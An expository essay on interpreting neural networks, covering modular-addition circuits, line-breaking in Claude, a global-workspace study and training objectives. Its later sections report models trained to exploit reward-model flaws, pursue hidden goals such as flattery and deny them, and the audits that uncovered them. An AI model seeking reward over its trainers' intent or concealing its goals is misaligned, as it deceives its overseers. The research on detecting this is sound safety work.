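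Swapping activity between two inputs is more informative. Suppose a network completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A researcher copies one part's activity from a run on "The capital of Italy is" into the run about France, and the output changes to "Rome". The part could carry the country, which later parts use to look up the capital, or it could already carry the answer. To find out which, she could copy the same activity into a run on "The language of France is". If the output changes to "Italian", the part carries the country.

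Causal abstraction makes this kind of test systematic. Atticus Geiger, Hanson Lu, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts introduced it to the study of neural networks in 2021. The researcher writes an algorithm the network might be using and says which part of the network corresponds to each step. She then makes the same swap in the network and in the algorithm, and checks whether both give the same output.

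For example, a researcher might propose that a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, first computes x + y, carries this subtotal in a certain group of units, and then adds z. To test this, she runs the network on 2, 3 and 4, but replaces the group's activity with its activity from a run on 5, 6 and 8. If she is right, the subtotal changes from 5 to 11, and the network adds 4 to get 15. If the units had a different role, the output would be different.

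| What the units carry | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 15 |
| x alone | 12 |
| y + z | 16 |
| The final total | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

The reasoning is the same as in the odds formula, except that the researcher creates the evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses. She has to repeat the test with many pairs of inputs, since one output could be right by chance. A match is also weaker evidence if she tried many ways of pairing the algorithm with the network before finding one that worked.

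She might also ask how much of a part's work the proposed role accounts for. To measure this, she replaces the part with a short program that does only what she thinks the part does:

share explained = (error without the part − error with the program) / (error without the part − error of the intact network)

If the error is 3.00 with the part, 3.10 without it and 3.08 with a program performing the proposed role in its place, that role explains 20 percent of the part's contribution. Researchers describe induction heads as attention heads that complete repeated patterns: if B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, they raise the score of B. Participants in the dialogue thought that this role explained around 10 to 20 percent of the heads' contribution. One head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, lowers the score of words that the network would otherwise be too likely to repeat.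 That role explained 77 percent of the head's contribution, but a more specific account of how the head does this explained only 30 to 40 percent.

An explanation can score a high percentage on this measure and still leave out what matters. One participant pointed out that GPT-2 Small already gets most of the way to GPT-4, a far more capable model, so an explanation of GPT-4 could score well and leave out everything that GPT-4 does better. The participant thought that large models might need explanations that account for about 99 percent. Another replied that the important differences might be concentrated in a few places, so a partial explanation could still cover them. The first participant's objection applies to any measure that averages over ordinary text, because most of that text is easy to predict.

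### A clock with 113 hours

One of the most complete explanations of a trained network is of a very small one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to add modulo 113, and then analyzed them. In this kind of addition, the total starts again at 0 whenever it reaches 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

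The researchers trained the network on some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5.

A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network instead used waves. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains the first step as placing each number on a circle. For a number a, the network represents cos(wa) and sin(wa), where

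w = 2πk / 113

and k is a whole number, called the frequency, that determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network then combines the positions of the two numbers using the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

We can trace 100 + 20 through these steps. With k = 1, each number is about 3.19 degrees further round the circle than the one before it.

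| Number | Position | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 318.58° | 0.7499 | −0.6615 |
| 20 | 63.72° | 0.4428 | 0.8966 |

The first identity gives 0.7499 × 0.4428 + 0.6615 × 0.8966, which is about 0.925. The second gives about 0.379. These are the cosine and sine of 22.3 degrees, the position of 7. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because going past the top of the circle has the same effect.

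To produce an answer, the network gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

This is 1 when c is the right answer and less for every other number. But with k = 1, the score for 8 is 0.998, so the network could easily output 8 instead of 7. Other frequencies help separate them. With k = 50, neighbouring numbers are almost on opposite sides of the circle, and 8 scores −0.935. If the network adds the scores for the two frequencies, 7 gets 2 and 8 gets 0.06. The next highest scores are about 1.87, for 16 and 111, and a third frequency could lower those. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed used between three and eight frequencies.

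Nanda and colleagues checked the explanation by examining the network's weights and activity and by removing particular frequencies from the network. Removing frequencies is a better test here than removing units, because a single unit can contribute to several steps of the calculation, while a frequency has the same role throughout.

Researchers seem to have found the periodic patterns in the network before they formed the hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues, who include Nanda, write that researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect. The patterns were surprising enough to need an explanation, because if the network had merely memorised sums, there would be no reason for its weights to rise and fall regularly across the input numbers 0 to 112.

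This is a good case for starting with the parts, although the researchers did know what the whole network was for. That knowledge probably helped them choose a method, but it didn't tell them what any part did. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, is an obvious tool for a task in which the numbers go round in a circle. Someone who didn't know the task might not have tried it, or might not have recognised the result as addition.

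Once the clock was a known hypothesis, other researchers could start with it. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a search for the same waves in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another. The researchers chose modular addition because they already knew what a good solution looked like. They found the waves and showed, by changing the weights, that the network needed them for accurate answers. The guess narrowed their search, but it could have misled them, since other training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task.

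The role inferred from the finished network also helped explain a change that can be seen only during training. Networks on tasks like this one often learn the training sums long before they can answer new ones, and then improve quite suddenly, which researchers call grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they could measure how well the network performed with only those frequencies, and how well it performed without them. They found that the network first memorises sums, then gradually builds the wave-based circuit, and finally loses the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes how leftover memorisation acts as noise that hides the circuit, which is already there before performance jumps.

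### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

The modular addition network had one task, but a commercial language model has many. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a small one that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku performs. If a document has lines of roughly equal width, the model starts a new line when the next word won't fit.

Deciding when to start a new line is harder for a language model than for a person, because the model can't see the page. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented by whole numbers, without being told how many characters each one contains. In one example, the lines were at most 50 characters wide and the current line had 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more characters, including the space before it and the full stop, but only eight were left, so the model started a new line.

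Gurnee and colleagues wrapped the same prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They found ten features that each responded to a range of positions in the line. One responded most between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Features that responded later in the line covered wider ranges. The features resemble place cells in an animal's brain.

As the count rises, the model's activity follows a twisting curve through about six dimensions. A probe that assumes the count grows along a straight line still predicted it very well (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect), so someone who used only that probe could have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

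The curve makes sense once we know what the model does with it, which is to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. Suppose, as a simplification, that each count i is at an angle θi on a circle, as in the modular addition network. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate the current count by a fixed amount ε and compare it with the line width k. The match is

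cos(θ(i+ε))cos(θk) + sin(θ(i+ε))sin(θk) = cos(θ(i+ε−k))

The result of the comparison is greatest when k = i + ε, which means that ε characters remain, and this holds for any line width. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the comparison would multiply them, and i × k has no peak near the end of the line because it grows as either number grows.

The first boundary head that the researchers describe gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, so it can't distinguish all the relevant distances by itself. They then predicted that there must be more such heads, and they found others with different offsets. Together, the heads distinguish all the relevant distances.

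The model then compares the space left on the line with the length of the word it is about to produce. It represents these two lengths in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary calculated from average activity ranked a real line break above a place without one 91 percent of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues tested these roles in several ways. Removing the six dimensions that carry the count greatly worsened the model's predictions only where a new line was due. Replacing the count in those dimensions with a different count changed where the model broke the line.

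Gurnee and colleagues also used the explanation to predict a mistake. In some files that record changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" mark a place where it might make sense to restart the count. The heads that normally attend to the last line break also respond to these symbols. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, the model became less likely to start a new line when it should. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, but a few, mainly ones used in code, had a large one. Pairs that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from the last line break also tended to disrupt the model's line breaks more. The mistake is good evidence for the explanation because a reader of ordinary prose would have no reason to expect it.

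To test whether features were useful, the researchers first tried to do without them, using probes and swaps guided by their own idea of what the model must compute. They write that this "turned out poorly", and they learned what to look for from the features instead. Before that, they hadn't thought to distinguish the current count from the line width, hadn't expected the model to store the width only at line breaks, and had looked for quantities stored along a straight line.

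However, dozens of the features seemed vaguely connected with line breaks, and reading examples of text that activated them didn't show how they differed. Their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text wrapped at known widths. To design that text, the researchers needed a good idea of what the features might be for.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that they probably couldn't have reached this explanation without the features. They may be right, but they report one team's experience with one task, and the team works at a company that develops these methods. No second team tried the same problem with only probes and more time. The study also leaves part of the mechanism unexplained, such as how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width.

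Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same behaviour in open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia. They found that a model's size alone didn't determine how well it placed line breaks. They also found that automatically written descriptions of the features that tracked position could be wrong. A researcher who searched those descriptions for "position in the line" could therefore miss the features that represent it.

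### A theory borrowed from neuroscience

Anthropic's researchers have also tried starting with a function. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, tries to explain why people can report and reason about only a little of what their brains process. It holds that many specialised processes run at once, and that the brain selects a small part of their results and makes it available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a neuronal version of the theory.

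*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) asks whether a language model has something like the workspace that global workspace theory describes in people. The research team started with one property from the theory, that people can put the contents of the workspace into words. They looked for activity that makes a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later.

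To find it, they calculated how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect the final layer. They averaged this effect over many positions in a thousand texts, which gives a table of numbers, J, for each layer. If h is the activity at that layer and W is the table that the model normally uses to turn its final activity into word scores, then, apart from a rescaling step,

word scores = W × J × h

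The team calls this the J-lens. They use the term J-space for the part of the activity that a small number of the lens's word directions can account for, and they estimate that this part makes up no more than about 10 percent of the variation in activity at any layer.

The researchers had selected this activity for its effect on words, so it's not surprising that changing it altered what Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported. When they asked the model to think of a sport and then replaced "soccer" with "rugby" in the J-space, it named rugby. It was less certain that the activity would have the other properties, such as being used for reasoning that the model didn't put into words.

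For example, when the model was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the J-lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Swaps of this kind gave the expected answer on 70 percent of 50 such prompts.

The direction for "spider" might have worked only because it overlaps with the direction for "8". To check this, a second experiment swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17 percent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number.

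They next tested whether many processes can use the same representation. When they replaced the model's representation of France with that of China in questions about France's capital, language and continent, all three answers changed to the correct ones for China. But across 16 kinds of question, the swap produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. Swaps worked well for countries but badly for number words. They suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that the J-lens finds the wrong directions for them.

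When the model continued a passage with lines of equal width, no character counts appeared in the J-lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. But when the model was asked for the length of a line, counts did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model seems to use one representation of the count to break lines and another to report it. Global workspace theory predicts this kind of difference between routine and flexible tasks, but the simpler idea that the model stores the results of its calculations somewhere does not.

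Removing the strongest contents of the J-space had similarly selective effects. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a sentence was grammatical, but it became much worse at multi-step questions and at writing sonnets. Anthropic wrote in a summary that without its J-space Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That overstates the result, because the model did much better on mathematical problems when it could write out its working.

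### Does the model have a workspace?

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond and published their comments in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache were enthusiastic but pointed out several differences from the brain. In their theory, loops between brain areas keep information in the workspace active, but a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. They also thought the J-space's capacity, which the team estimated at 25 simultaneous concepts, was high, since people can usually hold only three or four things in mind. Later tests suggested that the J-space typically holds only one or two coherent ideas in any layer, and about six in total.

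Their most useful criticism concerned a prediction the team hadn't yet tested. They argued that information enters the brain's workspace suddenly. A faint stimulus either gets in or fades away, and a stimulus near the threshold sometimes gets in and sometimes fades. They suggested testing this in the model by giving it inputs of varying strength.

The team responded by blending the representations of two countries in different proportions and putting the blend into a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it switched abruptly from one country to the other. The theory predicts this switch, but it might also happen in any network that has to settle on a single meaning for each word. A network trained on a task that requires no reporting or flexible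 reasoning would be a useful comparison. If it switched just as abruptly, the original result would be weak evidence for a workspace.

Patrick Butlin and his co-authors, in the same collection, distinguished three claims. The weakest is that a model has some representations that it can report and reason with. A stronger claim is that these representations belong to one connected stream, with common mechanisms controlling what enters it. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace as the theory describes it, linking separate specialised processes. They thought the study provided strong evidence for the first claim but not yet for the others. The J-lens selects directions that have large effects on later words, but directions could have such effects without belonging to a single system.

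The lens can find only concepts that correspond to single tokens. If the model has a real workspace, the J-space is probably a rough approximation of it, missing some of its contents and including things that don't belong.

The word "workspace" also suggests claims about consciousness that the experiments didn't test. The team takes no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small part of the work on an open model, concludes that the results don't settle the question.

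In a commentary, Neel Nanda asks whether a simpler hypothesis would explain the results. A model that calculates an answer in several steps has to keep the intermediate results somewhere, and if many later parts use them, it is efficient to store them in a consistent form. One would therefore expect something like a working memory even without knowing about global workspace theory. In Nanda's view, the study provides strong evidence for such a memory, and the comparison with the brain is its least interesting claim. He accepts that the theory seemed to make useful predictions but warns against reading too much into a fit described after the fact.

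Nanda and his students also tried to repeat some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Several worked at least moderately well, including those on translation. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was weaker or because the team had made a mistake. On questions with a hidden intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. So replacing France may have worked partly because this model represents France and Paris similarly, and the ambiguity between a country and its capital arises here too. Anthropic's check of which swap took effect first is good evidence against this explanation in Claude, but it may not apply to other models.

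Anthropic's researchers started from a theory of the brain, which led them to run experiments they might not otherwise have tried, such as comparing how the model breaks lines with how it reports a line's length. The theory also gave outsiders specific predictions to challenge. Most of the findings would be just as useful if the model turned out to have a working memory but no global workspace.

A method that starts from a guess can also uncover something unexpected. Some Chinese phrases are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, so the J-lens can detect some ideas in Qwen that would take several tokens in English. While repeating the experiments, Nanda's team noticed phrases meaning "what does it mean" after ambiguous text, such as a line that could be either prose or poetry. When the team pushed the activity away from these phrases, Qwen became less likely to recognise puns and poems. Normally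 it explained the joke in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but after this change it praised eggs as a breakfast food.

Nanda's team suggests the phrases may mark a procedure for working out what kind of text the model is reading. But the team tested only a few prompts, chosen because the phrases appeared in them. Simply removing the phrases also had little effect. The phrases could just be a sign that the text is ambiguous, and pushing the activity away from them might disrupt the model in some other way.

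## Does the training objective tell us what a network is for?

The people who train a language model write down its objective, whereas nobody can look up what natural selection was improving when it shaped the hippocampus. For most of the training, the objective is to predict the next word of internet text accurately. Knowing this helps predict how a model will behave, especially which mistakes it will make, but it helps much less in working out what a particular unit or attention head does.

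### Predicting mistakes from the training task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for starting with the objective in *Embers of Autoregression*. (Autoregression means next-word prediction.) They ask what problem a system developed to solve, and derive its likely strengths and weaknesses from the answer. In an example they borrow from biology, Clark's nutcrackers hide thousands of seeds and have to find them months later, so one would expect them to have good spatial memory. The nutcrackers do better on tests of it than scrub jays, related birds that depend less on stored seeds.

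A language model has to choose a likely continuation of its input. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an output is proportional to two factors:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

If a task has only one right answer, the first factor should determine it, however common that answer is in ordinary text. But a network learns the first factor imperfectly. Suppose it is decoding a message that ends "a bridge of their owl", and it estimates that the coded letters are nine times as likely to stand for "owl" as for "own". If "own" is 100 times as likely as "owl" to end that sentence, the odds are about 11 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. If the message ended in "own", the same imperfect knowledge would do no harm. McCoy and colleagues are describing the problem a model has to solve, which is Marr's computational level. They don't claim that the model calculates the two factors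 separately.

They tested the prediction with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. They gave GPT-4, then one of the most capable models, sentences coded with a shift of 13. It decoded 51 percent of ordinary news sentences correctly, but only 13 percent of scrambled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They also changed single words in ordinary sentences, and GPT-4 often changed them back. For example, it decoded "owl" as "own" and "otters" as "others".

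The size of the shift mattered too, even with ordinary sentences:

| Shift | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | about 50% |
| Any other | below 3% |

A person who can decode shift ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3 can also decode one with a shift of 2. But the most common shifts in internet text are 1, 3 and 13. Writers use a shift of 1 to explain the cipher, Julius Caesar used 3, and forum users hide spoilers with 13.

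GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which doesn't fit the prediction, because 13 was by far the most common shift in the text sample that the researchers examined. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from their sample. That is possible, but the prediction is harder to refute if unseen data can explain the exceptions.

Their sorting experiment has a better control. GPT-4 put 80 percent of word lists into alphabetical order correctly, but only 32 percent into reverse alphabetical order, which people mention about 150 times less often. The gap does not seem to arise simply because reversing an order is harder. People mention ascending and descending order about equally often for numbers, and GPT-4 scored 82 percent on ascending order and 80 percent on descending.

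These results show that the statistics of internet text influence a model even on tasks where they are irrelevant, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of next-word prediction in particular. Almost any learner does better at what it has practised, and people also misread "owl" as the more common word "own". Measuring the objective's contribution would require training networks on the same text for different tasks and comparing their errors, as neuroscientists do when they train one network on faces and another on objects.

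### Models that also learn to reason

GPT-4 is now several generations old. Since 2024, companies have also trained language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems correctly, usually after writing out a chain of reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained this way.

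o1 was still more accurate when the correct answer was more likely. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. GPT-4 could form a word from the first letters of the words in a list 76 percent of the time, but from the second letters only 3 percent of the time. o1 succeeded 100 and 99.9 percent of the time. However, o1 used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared when sorting was made harder by using words that all began with the same letter.

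*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar tendency in DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning users can read. R1 decoded a nonsense message correctly but kept questioning its answer because the result "does not make sense in English". This single example doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that an output's probability can affect a model's reasoning as well as its answer. If a model decodes every message correctly, its accuracy won't show the effect, so testing the strongest models of 2026 would require using harder messages or counting the tokens they use.

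McCoy and colleagues argue that both findings fit their approach, because reinforcement learning made o1 better at reasoning and next-word prediction left it sensitive to probability. This is plausible, but if o1 had shown no sensitivity, they could have said that the later training had removed it. As with the Bayesian models of perception, researchers who combine two influences in an explanation need to say in advance how strong each one is.

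### Is the recipe easier to understand than the result?

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording wanted to shift attention from the trained network to the process that produces it. "What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?" (2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They conclude that the code is far easier to understand than the units and connections, and conjecture that the same is true of brains. In another 2019 paper, they joined Blake Richards and many others in recommending that neuroscientists describe brain circuits by an objective, a learning rule and an architecture.

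The code is a good explanation of why a network gets better at recognising objects, and why two networks with quite different weights can perform equally well. But it is short partly because it leaves out the training data. A network that can tell a spaniel from a setter learned the difference from photographs, and nobody can describe the contents of those photographs in 100 lines.

The code also doesn't show what mechanism training will produce. Nanda and his colleagues knew the full training setup for their modular addition network, but they found its waves only by examining the finished network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes a mathematical theory of training that would explain how such mechanisms develop. If it succeeded, researchers could perhaps derive a mechanism's parts from the training setup. For now, the paper calls mechanistic interpretability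 "largely a qualitative science".

Objectives might reveal more about the parts of a brain than about the parts of a language model. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) suggests that different brain areas optimize different objectives, and that these change over time. If so, knowing an area's objective would help explain that area in particular. A language model usually has one objective at a time for all of its parts, so the objective can't explain how their jobs differ.

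### Leftovers of training

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks many explanations of trained networks resemble the stories people told about animals before Darwin. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she recalls that Europeans once thought a bird that fed a cuckoo chick was being a good host. Knowing how cuckoos evolved makes it clear that the bird is being tricked.

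Saphra suggests that some structures in a network may be like the human tailbone, which has lost its original function. For instance, a network may memorise examples early in training and later have no use for them. Other structures may be side effects of training that never had a function. A researcher who examines only the finished network could mistake either kind for an important part. Saphra therefore recommends repeating an analysis on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. She accepts that simple claims don't require this, and that claims about causes still require experiments.

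One of her examples is the class-selective neuron, a unit in an image-recognition network that responds much more strongly to one class of image, such as cats, than to others. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos tested whether networks need such units in "Selectivity Considered Harmful" (2020). They measured each unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (A − B) / (A + B)

where A is its average response to its favourite class and B is its average response to all the others. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Leavitt and Morcos then added the average selectivity to the quantity that training reduces:

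new objective = classification error + c × average selectivity

Training penalises selective units when c is positive and encourages them when c is negative. Penalising them raised one network's accuracy on new images by over 2 percent. In another network, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity to two-fifths of its usual level without affecting accuracy, and cutting it nearly to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 percent. Encouraging selectivity made every network less accurate.

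In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra cites this kind of result as a sign that selective neurons may be vestigial. By itself, the result shows only that a network can learn to do without them. An olive-pitter with a straight blade might work as well as one with an X-shaped blade, but removing the X-shaped blade from an existing pitter would still ruin it. To learn whether an ordinary network uses its selective neurons, researchers have to silence them in that network.

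In "On the Special Role of Class-Selective Neurons in Early Training" (2023), Omkar Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, tested the role of these neurons at different stages of training. Selective neurons appeared during the first few passes through the training images, then became much less common. Silencing them had the largest effect during this early period. Penalising selectivity from the start harmed the finished network, but penalising it later made little difference. So in these networks, many selective neurons do seem to be left over from early training, when they were useful. But silencing face-selective units in finished networks can impair face recognition, so not all selective units are leftovers.

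Training can also provide evidence that a structure does have a function. "Sudden Drops in the Loss" (2023), by Angelica Chen, Saphra and their colleagues, describes a masked language model, which learns by filling in missing words. During training, the model developed attention heads that each followed one grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that immediately afterwards the model became much better at some difficult points of grammar.

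The order of events could have been a coincidence, so Chen and her colleagues also trained models with a penalty on this structure. These models failed to learn the grammar properly, which is much stronger evidence that the heads contribute to it. But when the team applied the penalty only briefly, early in training, the finished model was better than usual. The structure apparently competes with something else that is useful to learn first. All of these models had the same objective, filling in missing words, and nobody could have predicted from it that the grammar heads would be necessary for one ability and would temporarily interfere with others.

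### Does gradient descent select?

A leftover is something that once had a selected function. It isn't obvious that anything in a network ever has one, because gradient descent adjusts weights without anything in the network reproducing or dying.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training confers functions much as natural selection does. Arrangements of weights that reduce the error tend to persist, so the function of an arrangement is what it did to reduce the error. Mutations are random, while gradient descent moves each weight in a helpful direction, but they think this difference doesn't matter because both processes improve something and so provide a standard by which a part can work properly or fail. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also counts gradient descent as selection, and compares its directed changes to selective breeding,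 in which the breeder controls how the offspring vary.

The two processes are also close mathematically. Suppose a program makes a tiny random change to all the weights, keeps the change if the error falls, and otherwise undoes it. On average, the changes it keeps point in the direction that reduces the error fastest, because movements to either side of that direction cancel out. Gradient descent moves in the same direction. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) confirmed the match in simulations of a network with 90 weights, and found that it was closer when the random changes were smaller.

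This doesn't settle the matter, because a historical account of function depends on how a thing came about, and two different histories can produce the same result. The philosopher Justin Garson holds that a part has a function only if, within a population, parts of its kind lasted longer or left more copies because of what they did. Gradient descent adjusts a single network, so there are no rival versions for it to outcompete, as there are among variants produced by random mutation.

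However, patterns inside the network may compete with one another. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes the random starting weights as a source of variation, in which gradient descent strengthens useful patterns and weakens others. Something like this happened in the modular addition network, where the wave-based circuit gradually replaced the memorised answers.

Many training programs encourage this kind of competition through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a step size of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight that does nothing to reduce the error loses half its value in about 6,900 steps. A weight that is still large after long training with weight decay has therefore probably been useful. Without weight decay, a useless weight can stay where it started, so its presence in the finished network is not evidence that it has a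 function.

On Larry Wright's definition, a part's function is what it does that explains why it is there. Parts of a trained network seem to have selected functions in this sense, since gradient descent strengthens a connection because doing so reduces the error. But this gives every useful weight in a language model the same function, helping to predict text. To say what a particular attention head is for, a researcher still has to find out *how* it helps, because the training objective doesn't specify this.

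The selected function may also differ from the one people had in mind. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary program, SmartCredit, that gives a woman a credit score. The bank tells her that nothing in the program's structure makes it a judge of creditworthiness. With other training data, the same program could have learned to estimate people's political views. It judges credit because its programmers trained it to match scores that human assessors had given past customers. If those assessors were unfair to people from one part of town, a program that repeats the unfairness is doing what training selected it to do, even though the bank wanted something else.

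Some philosophers use selected functions to explain how a mental state can be about something, a theory called teleosemantics. Much of the doubt concerns this step from function to meaning. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that teleosemantics and its rivals cannot explain how a system begins to use its states to represent things, because they assume a system that already does. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that language models are a source of mental meaning, but thinks their words can be meaningful because the words belong to a language that people already use. Even if either is right, training could still confer functions, because something can have a function without being about anything, like a valve in a vein.

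### What a model has come to pursue

People can also confuse the training objective with a goal that the trained model pursues. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate sugar and fat when these were scarce, because the calories helped them survive and have children. People now enjoy doughnuts for their own sake, even when the extra calories harm them.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a simple case of this in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022). They trained a network to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the network often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward during training, so the objective did not determine which one the network would learn. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share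 of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

A language model has many more chances to learn something its trainers didn't intend, and the result may be harder to notice. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden goal in a model and ran a blind test to see whether people could discover it.

Companies often train a model using a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. Marks and his colleagues wrote documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on the documents, then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents. This is good evidence that it had learned to seek high scores, because a model that had only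 learned a set of habits would not be expected to exploit the other flaws. Finally, they trained the model not to admit what it was doing.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. Between them, they examined features from sparse dictionary learning, tried to get revealing answers from the model, and searched the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed.

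The test shows that skilled people can find a hidden objective, but one failure is too few to show which kind of access matters most. The task was also easier than it might be with a real model, because the training data included documents about the flaws that the model exploited, and a goal that arises by accident may not be described in any document. Still, the detailed record of training helped the teams. Knowing only that the company had trained the model to predict text and score well with a reward model would not have distinguished it from models without the problem.

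### Audits by AI agents

Methods are hard to compare with one model and four teams. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. The 14 behaviours included flattery, loyalty to a particular country and opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour, the team trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

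The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. In each condition, it could talk to the model and use one other tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

Three tools worked best. The first had the model continue a plain text outside the usual conversation format. The second, taken from the 2025 audit, had it write the *user's* next message, which works because the model has learned to withhold information only in its own replies. The third supplied the first words of the model's answer. These tools were useful only when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them.

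| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Continuing a text, with help | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with help | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words, with help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without help | about 35% |
| Pushing the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than the best of these. They helped with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. Features from sparse dictionary learning, which human teams had used in 2025, made little difference for any type of model. The features may still have contained useful information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence by themselves, but that the investigator used them too little, couldn't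 separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. A stronger investigator might do better.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. With help continuing texts, the investigator succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned from documents, but on models that had learned from demonstrations it did only modestly better than with conversation alone. An auditor can therefore find very different clues in two models with the same hidden behaviour.

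The investigator didn't have the training data, so AuditBench can't show how much those data would have helped. AuditBench also set a lower standard of success than the 2025 audit. It counted the report "this model flatters people" as correct whether the model flattered people to win their approval or only because it had copied flattering conversations. To tell these two cases apart, an auditor would have to observe the model in a situation where flattery loses approval, a test like the one Langosco's team ran with the coin.

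## Can one network support several functional explanations?

Between February 2023 and October 2024, three teams explained the same kind of small network in three different ways. All three knew exactly what task the network performed and could read every weight, but this was evidently not enough to determine what its parts were doing.

### Two ways to combine shuffles

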